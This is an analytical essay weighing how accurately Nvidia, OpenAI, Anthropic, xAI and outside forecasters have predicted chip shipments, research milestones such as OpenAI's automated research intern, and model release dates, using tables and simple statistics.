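The argument for trusting Nvidia's roadmap is that most generations have arrived in or near the year it gave. A fair test of this uses the earliest date published for each product. A company that updates its chart every year can move a late product or, as with Rubin CPX, remove it, which can make the latest edition look more accurate than the company's record.

| Product | Earliest date given | Position in early December 2026 |
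|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2025 (given in 2023) | First racks in late 2024, larger volumes in early 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 (given in 2024) | In full production by March 2026 |
| Rubin | 2026 (given in 2024) | Production shipments in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Rubin CPX | End of 2026 (given in 2025) | Redesigned version reported for early 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber | Second half of 2027 (given in 2025) | Rack reportedly delayed to 2028, chip reportedly cut in half |

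Blackwell and Rubin are clear successes. Blackwell Ultra is probably another, since full production in March 2026 is consistent with first shipments in late 2025. So the defence holds for the main yearly generations at lead times of one to two years. This record is much better than that of the "GPT Next" slide, but three products are too few for a reliable base rate.

The successes and failures also differ in how much was new. Rubin went into the same Oberon rack as Blackwell, and Huang said its early testing had gone far more smoothly than Blackwell's, which was complicated by the new rack. Cloud companies got Rubin into service in about a month, half the time Blackwell had taken. Kyber combines a new rack with a new chip, and both have reportedly run into trouble. Rubin CPX seems to have been replaced by a different technology, which no study of Nvidia's manufacturing would have predicted.

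Other chip makers have mixed records. Oracle largely kept to the five-year roadmap it published after buying the computer maker Sun Microsystems, according to The Next Platform. Intel cancelled two chips, Rialto Bridge and Falcon Shores, after announcing them. Lockwood points out that companies normally cancel some chips, and have usually done so before the public knew the chips existed. Announcing chips earlier helps customers and suppliers prepare, but it also makes more cancellations public, even if companies cancel chips at the same rate.

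### From a new chip to a new model

Even when a roadmap gives the correct date for a chip, models trained on that chip may come out more than a year later. Microsoft got its first GB200 rack running in October 2024. By Lockwood's account, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which it had trained partly on such systems, in December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model trained entirely on them, in February 2026. The lags were 14 and 16 months. They are only a rough guide, because Lockwood disclaims any inside knowledge and the example covers one developer and one generation of chips.

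The same lag would put the first models trained on Rubin between May and July 2027, counting from the rack that Microsoft had running in March 2026. The estimate can also be counted from volume shipments. If large GB200 shipments began in the first quarter of 2025, as The Information expected, OpenAI's two models followed 9 to 13 months later. Rubin's production shipments began between late July and October 2026, which gives a range from roughly spring to late 2027. Rubin's quicker installation might shorten the wait, while a problem in training could lengthen it. Either way, Nvidia's chart lists Rubin under 2026, but models trained on it are unlikely to be released that year.

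New chips can affect customers sooner by running existing models than by training new ones. A developer short of capacity, as OpenAI was when it launched GPT-4.5, could use the first Rubin racks to serve a finished model within weeks of installing them. That might bring forward a release that was waiting for chips.

Nvidia's roadmap is less useful for predicting releases from developers that can train on other hardware. By Lockwood's count, only four of the top ten models depended exclusively on Nvidia at the time of the March 2026 conference, and none of the top three did. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic had built its models largely on capacity from Google and Amazon before it also turned to Nvidia. A year's delay to Kyber could slow OpenAI's plans but barely affect Google's.

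## OpenAI's dated research milestones

OpenAI's most precise dates are for internal milestones, whereas Nvidia's are for machines that customers can see arrive. In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI reported this success in the month it had named more than ten months earlier, which is the best reason so far to treat an AI developer's dates as forecasts.

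### The goals of October 2025

OpenAI presented the goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025, and Altman summarised them on X the next day. Kellogg (2025) reproduced the post in *Bluesky Thread*. Altman describes "internal goals" of an intern "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" and, by March 2028, "a true automated AI researcher". He immediately adds, "We may totally fail at this goal".

Altman named two goals before writing "this goal". The phrase most naturally refers to the 2028 researcher, which he named last and which better fits the "extraordinary potential impacts" he gave as his reason for going public. But he may have meant the whole programme, so the hedge could also cover the 2026 intern.

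Altman had called both dates "plausible" on the livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information reported Pachocki's version as what OpenAI "expects". A forecaster might give a 40 percent chance to something plausible and an 80 percent chance to something expected, so outsiders could not tell how confident the company was.

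The roadmap also left unclear exactly what it was predicting. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, Pachocki's roadmap described the intern as able to speed up researchers' work significantly through massive computation, and the 2028 system as able to complete large research projects independently. OpenAI had set the date before it settled the definition. Altman told the audience that the aim was to have the researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025).

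### The claim of September 2026

OpenAI published its definition of a research intern in the same post in which it announced it had reached this milestone. It defines a research intern as a system that can complete "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

| | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Speeds up researchers' work significantly | Carries out well-defined research tasks |
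| Human role | Implied by "intern" and "assistant" | Directs the system |
| Length of task | Not stated | Includes tasks of a few days |
| Computing power | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Not stated |
| Required success rate | Not stated | Not stated |

The new definition is a fair reading of the old label, since real interns get well-defined tasks and a supervisor. But the September wording describes tasks the system can do, whereas the October wording described an effect on research, which is hard to demonstrate. The new definition also omits the number of GPUs, the only figure in Altman's post that anyone could have checked.

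Much of the evidence in the announcement concerns how heavily researchers use AI agents, programs that work through a task by themselves. In mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents running for six hours each add up to three. Until June, the organisation had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

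Running time is an input, so an agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours solving the problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the figure as "more than three days of research output" for each day that people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully noted that OpenAI had not shown a matching gain in scientific output. OpenAI also had a commercial use for the figure, and repeated it in *The work now within reach* (2026), an essay on what customers gain from more capable models.

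The spending figures have the same weakness, because a switch to a more expensive model could raise them even if researchers delegated no more work. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, at the list prices outside customers pay. By October the figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to OpenAI's November follow-up report. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown as well.

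Success rates are a closer test of the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

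The November report gave rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), citing the report, notes that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate only those, the success rate rises without any change in the model, but it would fall if they began delegating more ambitious tasks.

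Agents' success depends at least as much on the type of work as on its length. They succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35 percent of requests to launch one and 25 percent of requests to write code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports success rates of 69 percent for communication and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

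The phrase "a few days" is the least supported part of the September claim. OpenAI's text gives success rates only for tasks that would take a person at most one working day, and agents working alone failed at about two-thirds of the longest of these even in October. Human direction, which the definition allows, would raise the rate. However, OpenAI's researchers prefer the agents to junior help. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. That is a tougher comparison than an intern, although the respondents work for the company that makes the model.

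### Who marked the work

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself. The site thought the numbers were probably accurate, but nobody outside the company could check them. It suggested watching OpenAI's releases instead, because better models arriving faster than before would settle whether AI was speeding up research.

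In OpenAI's defence, it published its methods and their limits. It explains that "researcher" includes managers and infrastructure staff, that the usage figures miss some activity, and that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with the metrics. It also discloses the human interventions even though they weaken its case, which suggests it wanted more than a headline.

This addresses the suspicion that OpenAI hid bad results, but a method published in September 2026 can't show what the company would have counted as failure in October 2025. The missing success rate matters most, because ability at research tasks rises gradually and someone has to choose the rate at which a system "can" do them. If the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose steadily from March to October, it passed 30 percent in May and 40 percent in August, and would pass 50 percent in November. Choosing a threshold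 of 50 percent instead of 30 percent would then move the date of success by six months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares OpenAI's November data with a popular type of chart from METR, which plots the length of task, in human working time, that AI models complete at a given success rate. According to Naam, extending that chart with scores from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index implies that the best models on 1 September 2026 could complete 27-hour tasks at the stricter threshold of 80 percent success. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

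OpenAI's agents handle tasks of about 12 minutes at an 80 percent success rate and two to four hours at a rate just under 50 percent, both far short of a few days. One weakness of Naam's comparison is that METR's tasks have known solutions, while a researcher's requests may not. If a quarter of the requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80 percent. Naam discusses this objection. Accounting for impossible requests would narrow the gap, but they probably can't explain a 133-fold difference on their own.

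OpenAI therefore met its first goal under a definition that it chose late and that a somewhat weaker system could also pass. This is still better than a vague slide, because OpenAI revisited the date it had set and published figures that a critic like Naam could use against the wider industry's forecasts.

Anthropic has kept a more open record for some of its safety goals. On 5 May 2026, it publicly logged that it had moved the target for the first phase of a set of ambitious research projects from 15 May to 30 September, saying it had shifted resources to another goal.

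OpenAI could still do something similar for March 2028. So far, its description of that goal has softened. In October 2025, the AI researcher was to deliver larger projects "autonomously", according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, whereas the September 2026 post describes one that "can work under human supervision". The two descriptions are compatible if the supervisor only sets the researcher's goal, but very different systems could count as success under them.

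OpenAI's agents still fall short mostly in judgement. High-level planning made up very little of their output. The researchers who pre-trained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Post-training and safety staff still attributed every idea they named to people.

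### A capability inside a company is not a release

OpenAI put nothing new on sale on 6 September. To reach a research milestone, a company needs a system that works well enough for its own staff, who can correct its mistakes and run it at great expense. A release also depends on safety tests, spare chips and a decision to sell. TechRadar's 2025 article did not separate research milestones from releases when it took the research goals as a sign that OpenAI wanted tools to improve workflows around the world.

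OpenAI met its intern milestone on time, but that was weak evidence that its product dates would hold. It had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra a few days before it announced the intern. Three weeks after the announcement, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

Some systems never reach customers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

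The intern could still affect release dates by speeding up the research behind later models. So far, though, OpenAI's use of agents appears to have grown much more than its rate of model improvement. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agent running time at OpenAI rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. It also reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. At the faster rate, a gain that used to take twelve months takes a little over ten. The overlap between the two periods hides some of the acceleration, but the speedup is still far below elevenfold.

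Anthropic's figures also shrink on closer examination. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research staff polled in March estimated that their own output had increased about four times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR later estimated that the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate is the most useful of the three for forecasting release dates because it measures the models rather than the work that went into them.

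It also came from outsiders, who spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's finding that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. OpenAI had shown the public more of its data than Anthropic did, but without an outside examiner.

### What Anthropic has published about 2027

Anthropic's forecasts are about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, which then does the same. In October 2026, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* stated that Anthropic's "own published timeline" places this in early 2027, but did not name a document.

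*When AI builds itself*, the company's main statement on the subject, gives no such date. Its timeline labels the stage at which AI systems build and train models themselves "20XX?", and the text calls self-improvement "not inevitable". It does forecast that in 2027 AI systems could handle tasks that take a person weeks, if the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling about every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026, and three doublings in a year would give 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. Naam's criticism also applies to this forecast, which extends a trend in test results that OpenAI's experience with real research tasks does not match.

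The early-2027 claim may be a garbled version of another prediction. The LessWrong post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* discusses a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. An AI could have those abilities before anyone let it train a successor.

Anthropic's founders have been more willing to give dates, but they were speaking for themselves. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told the Guardian that self-improvement could come between 2027 and 2030, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder, gave about a 60 percent chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved by the end of 2028, and a 30 percent chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder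 maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Clark's forecast is better than anything on OpenAI's roadmap because it names an event, a date and a probability.

Clark has since moved his estimate earlier, writing in the newsletter Import AI that full self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He based this partly on mathematical results that looked creative and partly on a new test of research judgement, in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by human experts at about a thirtieth of their cost. The test had only eight tasks and did not cover choosing which problem to work on, which OpenAI's researchers still think they do better than their agents. Pachocki has also given 2027 as the earliest year for a cascade of AI-discovered breakthroughs in how models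 learn, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

Anthropic as a company has published a threshold without a date. It treats self-improvement as a possible danger once AI doubles the pace of progress compared with the years before AI sped up the work. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached that point but was "less confident" of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. After METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Claims about a numerical threshold are easier to dispute than claims about OpenAI's "research intern" milestone, and people disputed Anthropic's claim within three months.

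Anthropic's chief executive has also argued against letting the trend continue unchecked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. If governments adopted these limits, full self-improvement might not happen in 2027 even if it were technically possible.

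## What companies said and what they released

OpenAI's research goals are a small part of what AI companies say about the future. Executives at these companies also discuss upcoming models in posts, interviews and launch announcements. They often give dates, which anyone can check against what the company released and when.

The table lists 15 public statements, made from spring 2024 to November 2026, in which a company or its chief executive said when customers would, or would not, get a named model. A statement about two models has a row for each. The lead time runs from the statement to the last day that would have satisfied it. If a statement set no clear last day, it counts as met only if the release fits every ordinary reading of its wording. All eight Grok rows are statements by Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models. His rocket company, SpaceX, has owned xAI since February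 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Lead time | Release | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Musk | Grok 2 in May | Under 3 months | 13 August 2024 | 2.5 months late |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku "later this year" | 6 months | 22 October 2024 | Met |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year" | 6 months | None | Never released |
| July 2024 | Musk | Grok 2 in August | 2 months | 13 August 2024 | Met |
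| 1 July 2024 | Musk | "Grok 3 end of year" | 6 months | February 2025 | 7 weeks late |
| 26 October 2024 | OpenAI | No Orion in 2024 | 2 months | 27 February 2025, as GPT-4.5 | Met |
| 12 February 2025 | Altman | GPT-4.5 in "weeks/months" | Weeks | 27 February 2025 | Met |
| 12 February 2025 | Altman | GPT-5 in "weeks/months" | No end date | 7 August 2025 | Impossible to score |
| June 2025 | Altman | GPT-5 "probably sometime this summer" | 3 months | 7 August 2025 | Met |
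| 7 August 2025 | Musk | Grok 5 "before the end of this year" | 5 months | None by early December 2026 | Over 11 months late |
| 19 August 2025 | Altman | A shorter wait for GPT-6 than for GPT-5 | 28 months | 4 September 2026 | Met |
| November 2025 | Musk | Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | 4.5 months | None by early December 2026 | Over 8 months late |
| 25 May 2026 | Musk | Grok 4.5 in two to three weeks | 3 weeks | 8 July 2026 | 3 weeks late |
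| August 2026 | Musk | Grok 5 before the end of 2026 | 5 months | None by early December 2026 | Still open |
| November 2026 | Musk | Grok 4.8 after a limited rollout and one to two weeks of refinement | 3 weeks | None by early December 2026 | At least 1 week late |

Companies met six of these statements and missed seven. One is still open and one is impossible to score.

The table probably makes companies look less accurate than they are, because reporters keep returning to famous products that are late, as they have with Grok 5, but rarely cover a small model that arrives in the promised quarter. There is also some bias the other way, because a company can delete a promise before anybody records it. Musk accounts for eight of the 15 rows, so the total reflects his habits more than the industry's.

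### Grok

Musk announced Grok 2 in March 2024. In July he moved its release date from May to August, partly because cleaning other companies' model output from the training data took a long time, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024). The model was already in fine-tuning when he gave the new date, and it came out in August.

Grok 3 was at a much earlier stage. Neowin's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 due in August* (2024) reproduces Musk's post of 1 July, in which he promised Grok 3 at the end of the year after training on 100,000 H100 chips. Training on that cluster began about three weeks later, and he then promised the "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December". The company built the cluster, Colossus, in 122 days, as Booth (2025) reported in TIME. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, seven weeks late, which is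 a small delay for a project that started with an unfinished data centre. Epoch AI's list of model releases dates Grok 3 to 9 April, 14 weeks late, perhaps because developers could use it only from then.

Musk's projected release dates for Grok 5 have been much less reliable. On 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote that Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year. At an investment conference in November, he moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026). Grok 5 missed that date too. In June 2026, as SpaceX prepared to list its shares, Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* noted that nobody outside the company knew when the model would come. In August, Musk reportedly told investors it would be out before the end of 2026, according to Anna's *What Is Grok 5?* (2026), a software vendor's blog post that relays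 other outlets' accounts of the call.

Each of these three dates was four to five months away when Musk gave it, so the expected release was no closer after a year. If the forecasts had been based on real progress, the wait should have become shorter. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that he said on 10 November 2026 that Grok 5 should beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months". If he meant a released model, that points to January or February 2027, after the date he had given investors.

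Even dates a few weeks away have slipped. Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) relays Musk's post of 25 May, which promised a release within three weeks. The model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters, had just finished pre-training. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* identifies it as Grok 4.5, which customers got on 8 July, 44 days after the post. When Musk gave the date, supervised fine-tuning, one part of post-training, was already under way, but reinforcement learning, which is hard to schedule, had not started.

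Grok 4.8 also took longer than Musk had indicated. In November he said that it had finished pre-training, that reinforcement learning was under way, and that a few users would get it that week, with one or two weeks of refinement to follow. *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026) reports that this period had passed by early December without a general release. It also reports that fans took a pale "9" in a teaser image to mean 9 December, though the company had confirmed nothing.

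### OpenAI's models and the press

OpenAI did what it said in all four of its statements that could be scored. However, its statements tended to be late or vague, and one of the four was a promise not to do something.

OpenAI made that promise, not to release Orion in 2024, after The Verge reported that the model would launch by December. The report is a useful press forecast to compare with the companies' own. The Verge's unnamed sources also said that Microsoft's engineers were preparing to run the model from November. According to The Decoder, Altman called the report "fake news" and "random fantasy", but OpenAI released Orion to paying customers 58 days after the end of December. The Verge's forecast missed by about as much as Musk's forecast for Grok 3 that winter, though The Verge had expected partners to get the model first. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says reports of OpenAI's next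 frontier model are fake news* (2024) noted that Altman's denial did not fully settle whether the report was true. OpenAI's statement the next day was a far more useful guide to timing than either the leak or the denial.

Most of the expectation that GPT-5 would arrive in 2024 also came from the press. Fast Company Middle East included GPT-5 in a round-up with Amazon's delayed upgrade to its Alexa assistant, but noted that OpenAI had never officially promised the model for that year. Altman had confirmed only that work on it had begun. In a March 2024 interview he said that OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first", but he gave no date for GPT-5. GPT-4o, the o1 reasoning models and GPT-4.5 all came out before it.

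Altman was more specific on 12 February 2025, when he said GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were "weeks/months" away, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*. GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later and GPT-5 came out after 25 weeks. If he meant weeks for GPT-4.5 and months for GPT-5, he was right about both. But someone who took "months" to mean two or three would have expected GPT-5 about three months too early, and Altman gave no date after which his forecast would clearly have been wrong.

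By June 2025 Altman had narrowed this to "Probably sometime this summer", adding "I don't know exactly when", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"*. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. His statement is the closest to a proper forecast of the company statements in the table, because it gives a season and acknowledges uncertainty.

Altman's remark about GPT-6 came twelve days after the GPT-5 launch. CNBC reported that the wait for GPT-6 would be shorter than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, in a passage quoted in *GPT-6*, a running collection of statements about the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* wrote that the company "wants to" ship on a faster timeline, which is a goal instead of a forecast. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4, so on either reading GPT-6 was due before 1 January 2028.

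OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Organisations got it first. Business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month began to get it a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). The wait was 13 months, compared with 29 in the only public schedule. OpenAI nevertheless said the model had taken extra time to meet its safety and alignment standards (NDTV Profit, 2026, *ChatGPT-6 Astra*). The release may therefore have been late by the company's private schedule, even though it was 16 months ahead of the public one.

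### Anthropic, Meta and Google

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised to release a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a larger one, Claude 3.5 Opus, "later this year". It released Haiku in October but never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and by December it had removed the words "later this year" from its model page, as Understanding AI noted. The next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Counting it as the promised model, nearly five months late, would be generous because it belonged to a new generation.

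Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* lists Claude 3.5 Opus and GPT-4.5 among strong models that were not available to users in early 2025 for "a grab bag of reasons". It argues that leading developers had been far enough ahead to take their time between training and release, and predicts that competition will make them ship sooner. If so, a developer's release dates from 2024 may be a poor guide to how quickly it releases models now.

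Meta's largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, is missing from the table because Meta seems never to have published a release date for it. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) covered the reported delay that May. Epoch AI's list, which runs to August 2026, includes the two smaller Llama 4 models from April 2025 and Meta's later Muse Spark models, but not Behemoth. Customers expecting Behemoth lost as much as those waiting for Claude 3.5 Opus, although Meta broke no promise under the table's rule.

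Google has no row either, because it apparently set no date for a large Gemini 1.5. Understanding AI pointed out in December 2024 that Google had released medium and small Gemini 1.5 models that year but no large one, and that its last large model was more than a year old. Comparing companies by hit rate would favor those that publish no dates, because they can't miss any.

### Whether accuracy falls with lead time

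Forecasts should be less accurate the further ahead they reach, because more can go wrong. The table is weakly consistent with this. Companies met four of the seven scored statements with lead times of three months or less, and two of the six with longer lead times.

This is little evidence that lead time matters. If lead time made no difference and the six hits fell at random among the 13 scored statements, the seven shorter-range statements would still get four or more of them 38 percent of the time.

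Who gave a release date seems to matter more than how far ahead they gave it. Musk met one of his seven scored statements, while OpenAI and Anthropic together met five of six. If those six hits were spread at random across the 13 statements, Musk would have one or none about 2.5 percent of the time. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the test was chosen after the pattern was noticed and two of Musk's misses are about Grok 5. Even so, the difference is probably large enough to help readers judge a date.

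The size of the misses doesn't depend consistently on lead time either. Musk promised Grok 3 six months ahead, and it took about 25% longer than he said. He promised Grok 4.5 three weeks ahead, and it took more than twice as long as he said. The wait for Grok 5 is already more than three times as long as he first said.

Speakers' records differ partly because some give more precise dates than others. Musk names a month or a quarter, so his misses are easy to spot, whereas a forecast of "weeks/months" can't be proved wrong for a long time. Chip makers are as precise as Musk and more accurate, at least for their main yearly products, but they base their dates on factory orders and customers' building plans.

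### How little ten statements can prove

Two of the statements OpenAI met were easier to meet than the rest. It could keep its promise about Orion by doing nothing, and it had 28 months to fulfil its remark about GPT-6. Without those two, and with Grok 5's two missed dates counted as one, companies met four of ten statements.

Companies met four of the ten dates, or 40 percent, but ten statements are too few to estimate precisely the rate they would achieve over hundreds. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 17 to 69 percent. If the true rate were 17 percent, ten statements would produce 1.7 hits on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 1.2. Four hits would then be about two standard deviations above the average, which is unusual but possible. If the true rate were 69 percent, the average would be 6.9 hits and the standard deviation about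 1.5, so four hits would be about two standard deviations below the average. Every rate between 17 and 69 percent fits the data better than either endpoint.

So the same record is compatible with companies meeting anywhere from one date in six to more than two in three. A hundred statements with 40 hits would narrow the range to between 31 and 50 percent, but AI companies have not made a hundred datable promises about named models, or at least nobody has collected them. The range for the ten statements is itself too narrow, because the calculation treats them as independent, when several come from the same person talking about the same family of models.

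### Why frequent releases flatter vague forecasts

AI companies now release models so often that a loosely worded forecast rarely fails. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until The Decoder published *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

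That frequency can be turned into the chance that a vague forecast succeeds. Suppose new leaders arrive at random at a steady rate, with a median wait of seven weeks. The chance of at least one new leader within w weeks is then

1 − 2^(−w/7)

which is 72 percent for a quarter (13 weeks), 92 percent for half a year and over 99 percent for a year. Anyone who said every July that "a much better model is coming by the end of the year" would be right almost every time, without knowing anything about any company's plans. Real releases cluster, because rivals answer one another, so the true figures are somewhat different. The conclusion survives that.

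A single company's releases are nearly as frequent. Between GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, Epoch AI lists ten days on which OpenAI released a model, and the longest gap between them was 65 days. An OpenAI executive who said on any day in that period that a new model was less than ten weeks away would have been right.

A prediction that names a specific model is much less likely to come true by luck. If a particular model is equally likely to appear at any time in the next two years, the chance that it appears in a given quarter is one in eight. So "a better model next quarter" is nearly six times as likely to come true by luck as "GPT-7 next quarter", though the two predictions can sound similar.

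Grok 5 missed its dates, but in the meantime xAI released Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.20, a test version of Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.5. Grok 4.20 came out on 17 February 2026, in the quarter Musk had given for Grok 5. If he had promised "our next big model" for that quarter, or if xAI had called that release Grok 5, the table would count his forecast as correct. The "GPT Next" slide was similarly flexible, because the name could have referred to any of several products.

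### How outside forecasters have done

People with no control over a company's plans have also made forecasts about AI, and some have tracked their accuracy more carefully than the companies have. Most of them forecast AI's capabilities or effects rather than release dates.

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. It then graded the answers with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI systems will match or surpass people. For five of the questions, respondents forecast the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year.

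| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

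Two of the five median forecasts were almost exact, although FrontierMath scores rose twentyfold that year. Hacking ability surprised the forecasters most. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores in a sensitive area. People who expected very advanced AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts but were no more accurate.

The forecasters did worse on consequences than on benchmark scores. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. They also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of those questions had a clear answer, and all three ratings rose. The median forecasts had been 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for a model's ability to act on its own and 30 percent for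 chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Their Brier scores are 0.32, 0.25 and 0.98, and the average of 0.52 is slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. But unlike a benchmark score, which continues a measured trend, a risk rating depends partly on a company's decision, as a release date does.

The annual State of AI Report (2026) comes closer to forecasting events. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, with a range of about 36 to 59 percent because the sample is small. The writers grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict.

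The rate is close to companies' 46 percent (six in 13) in the first table, but the two figures aren't comparable. Companies should do much better because they are predicting their own launches and know their schedules, while the report's writers deliberately predict unusual events that other people control, such as a takeover collapsing.

The report's misses have "Timing, more than direction" in common. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China. Its writers marked that wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which also came true too late to count. Up to the 2024 edition, with half credit for partial hits, they scored 75 percent on what companies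 would do and build, their best subject, and 44 percent on hardware.

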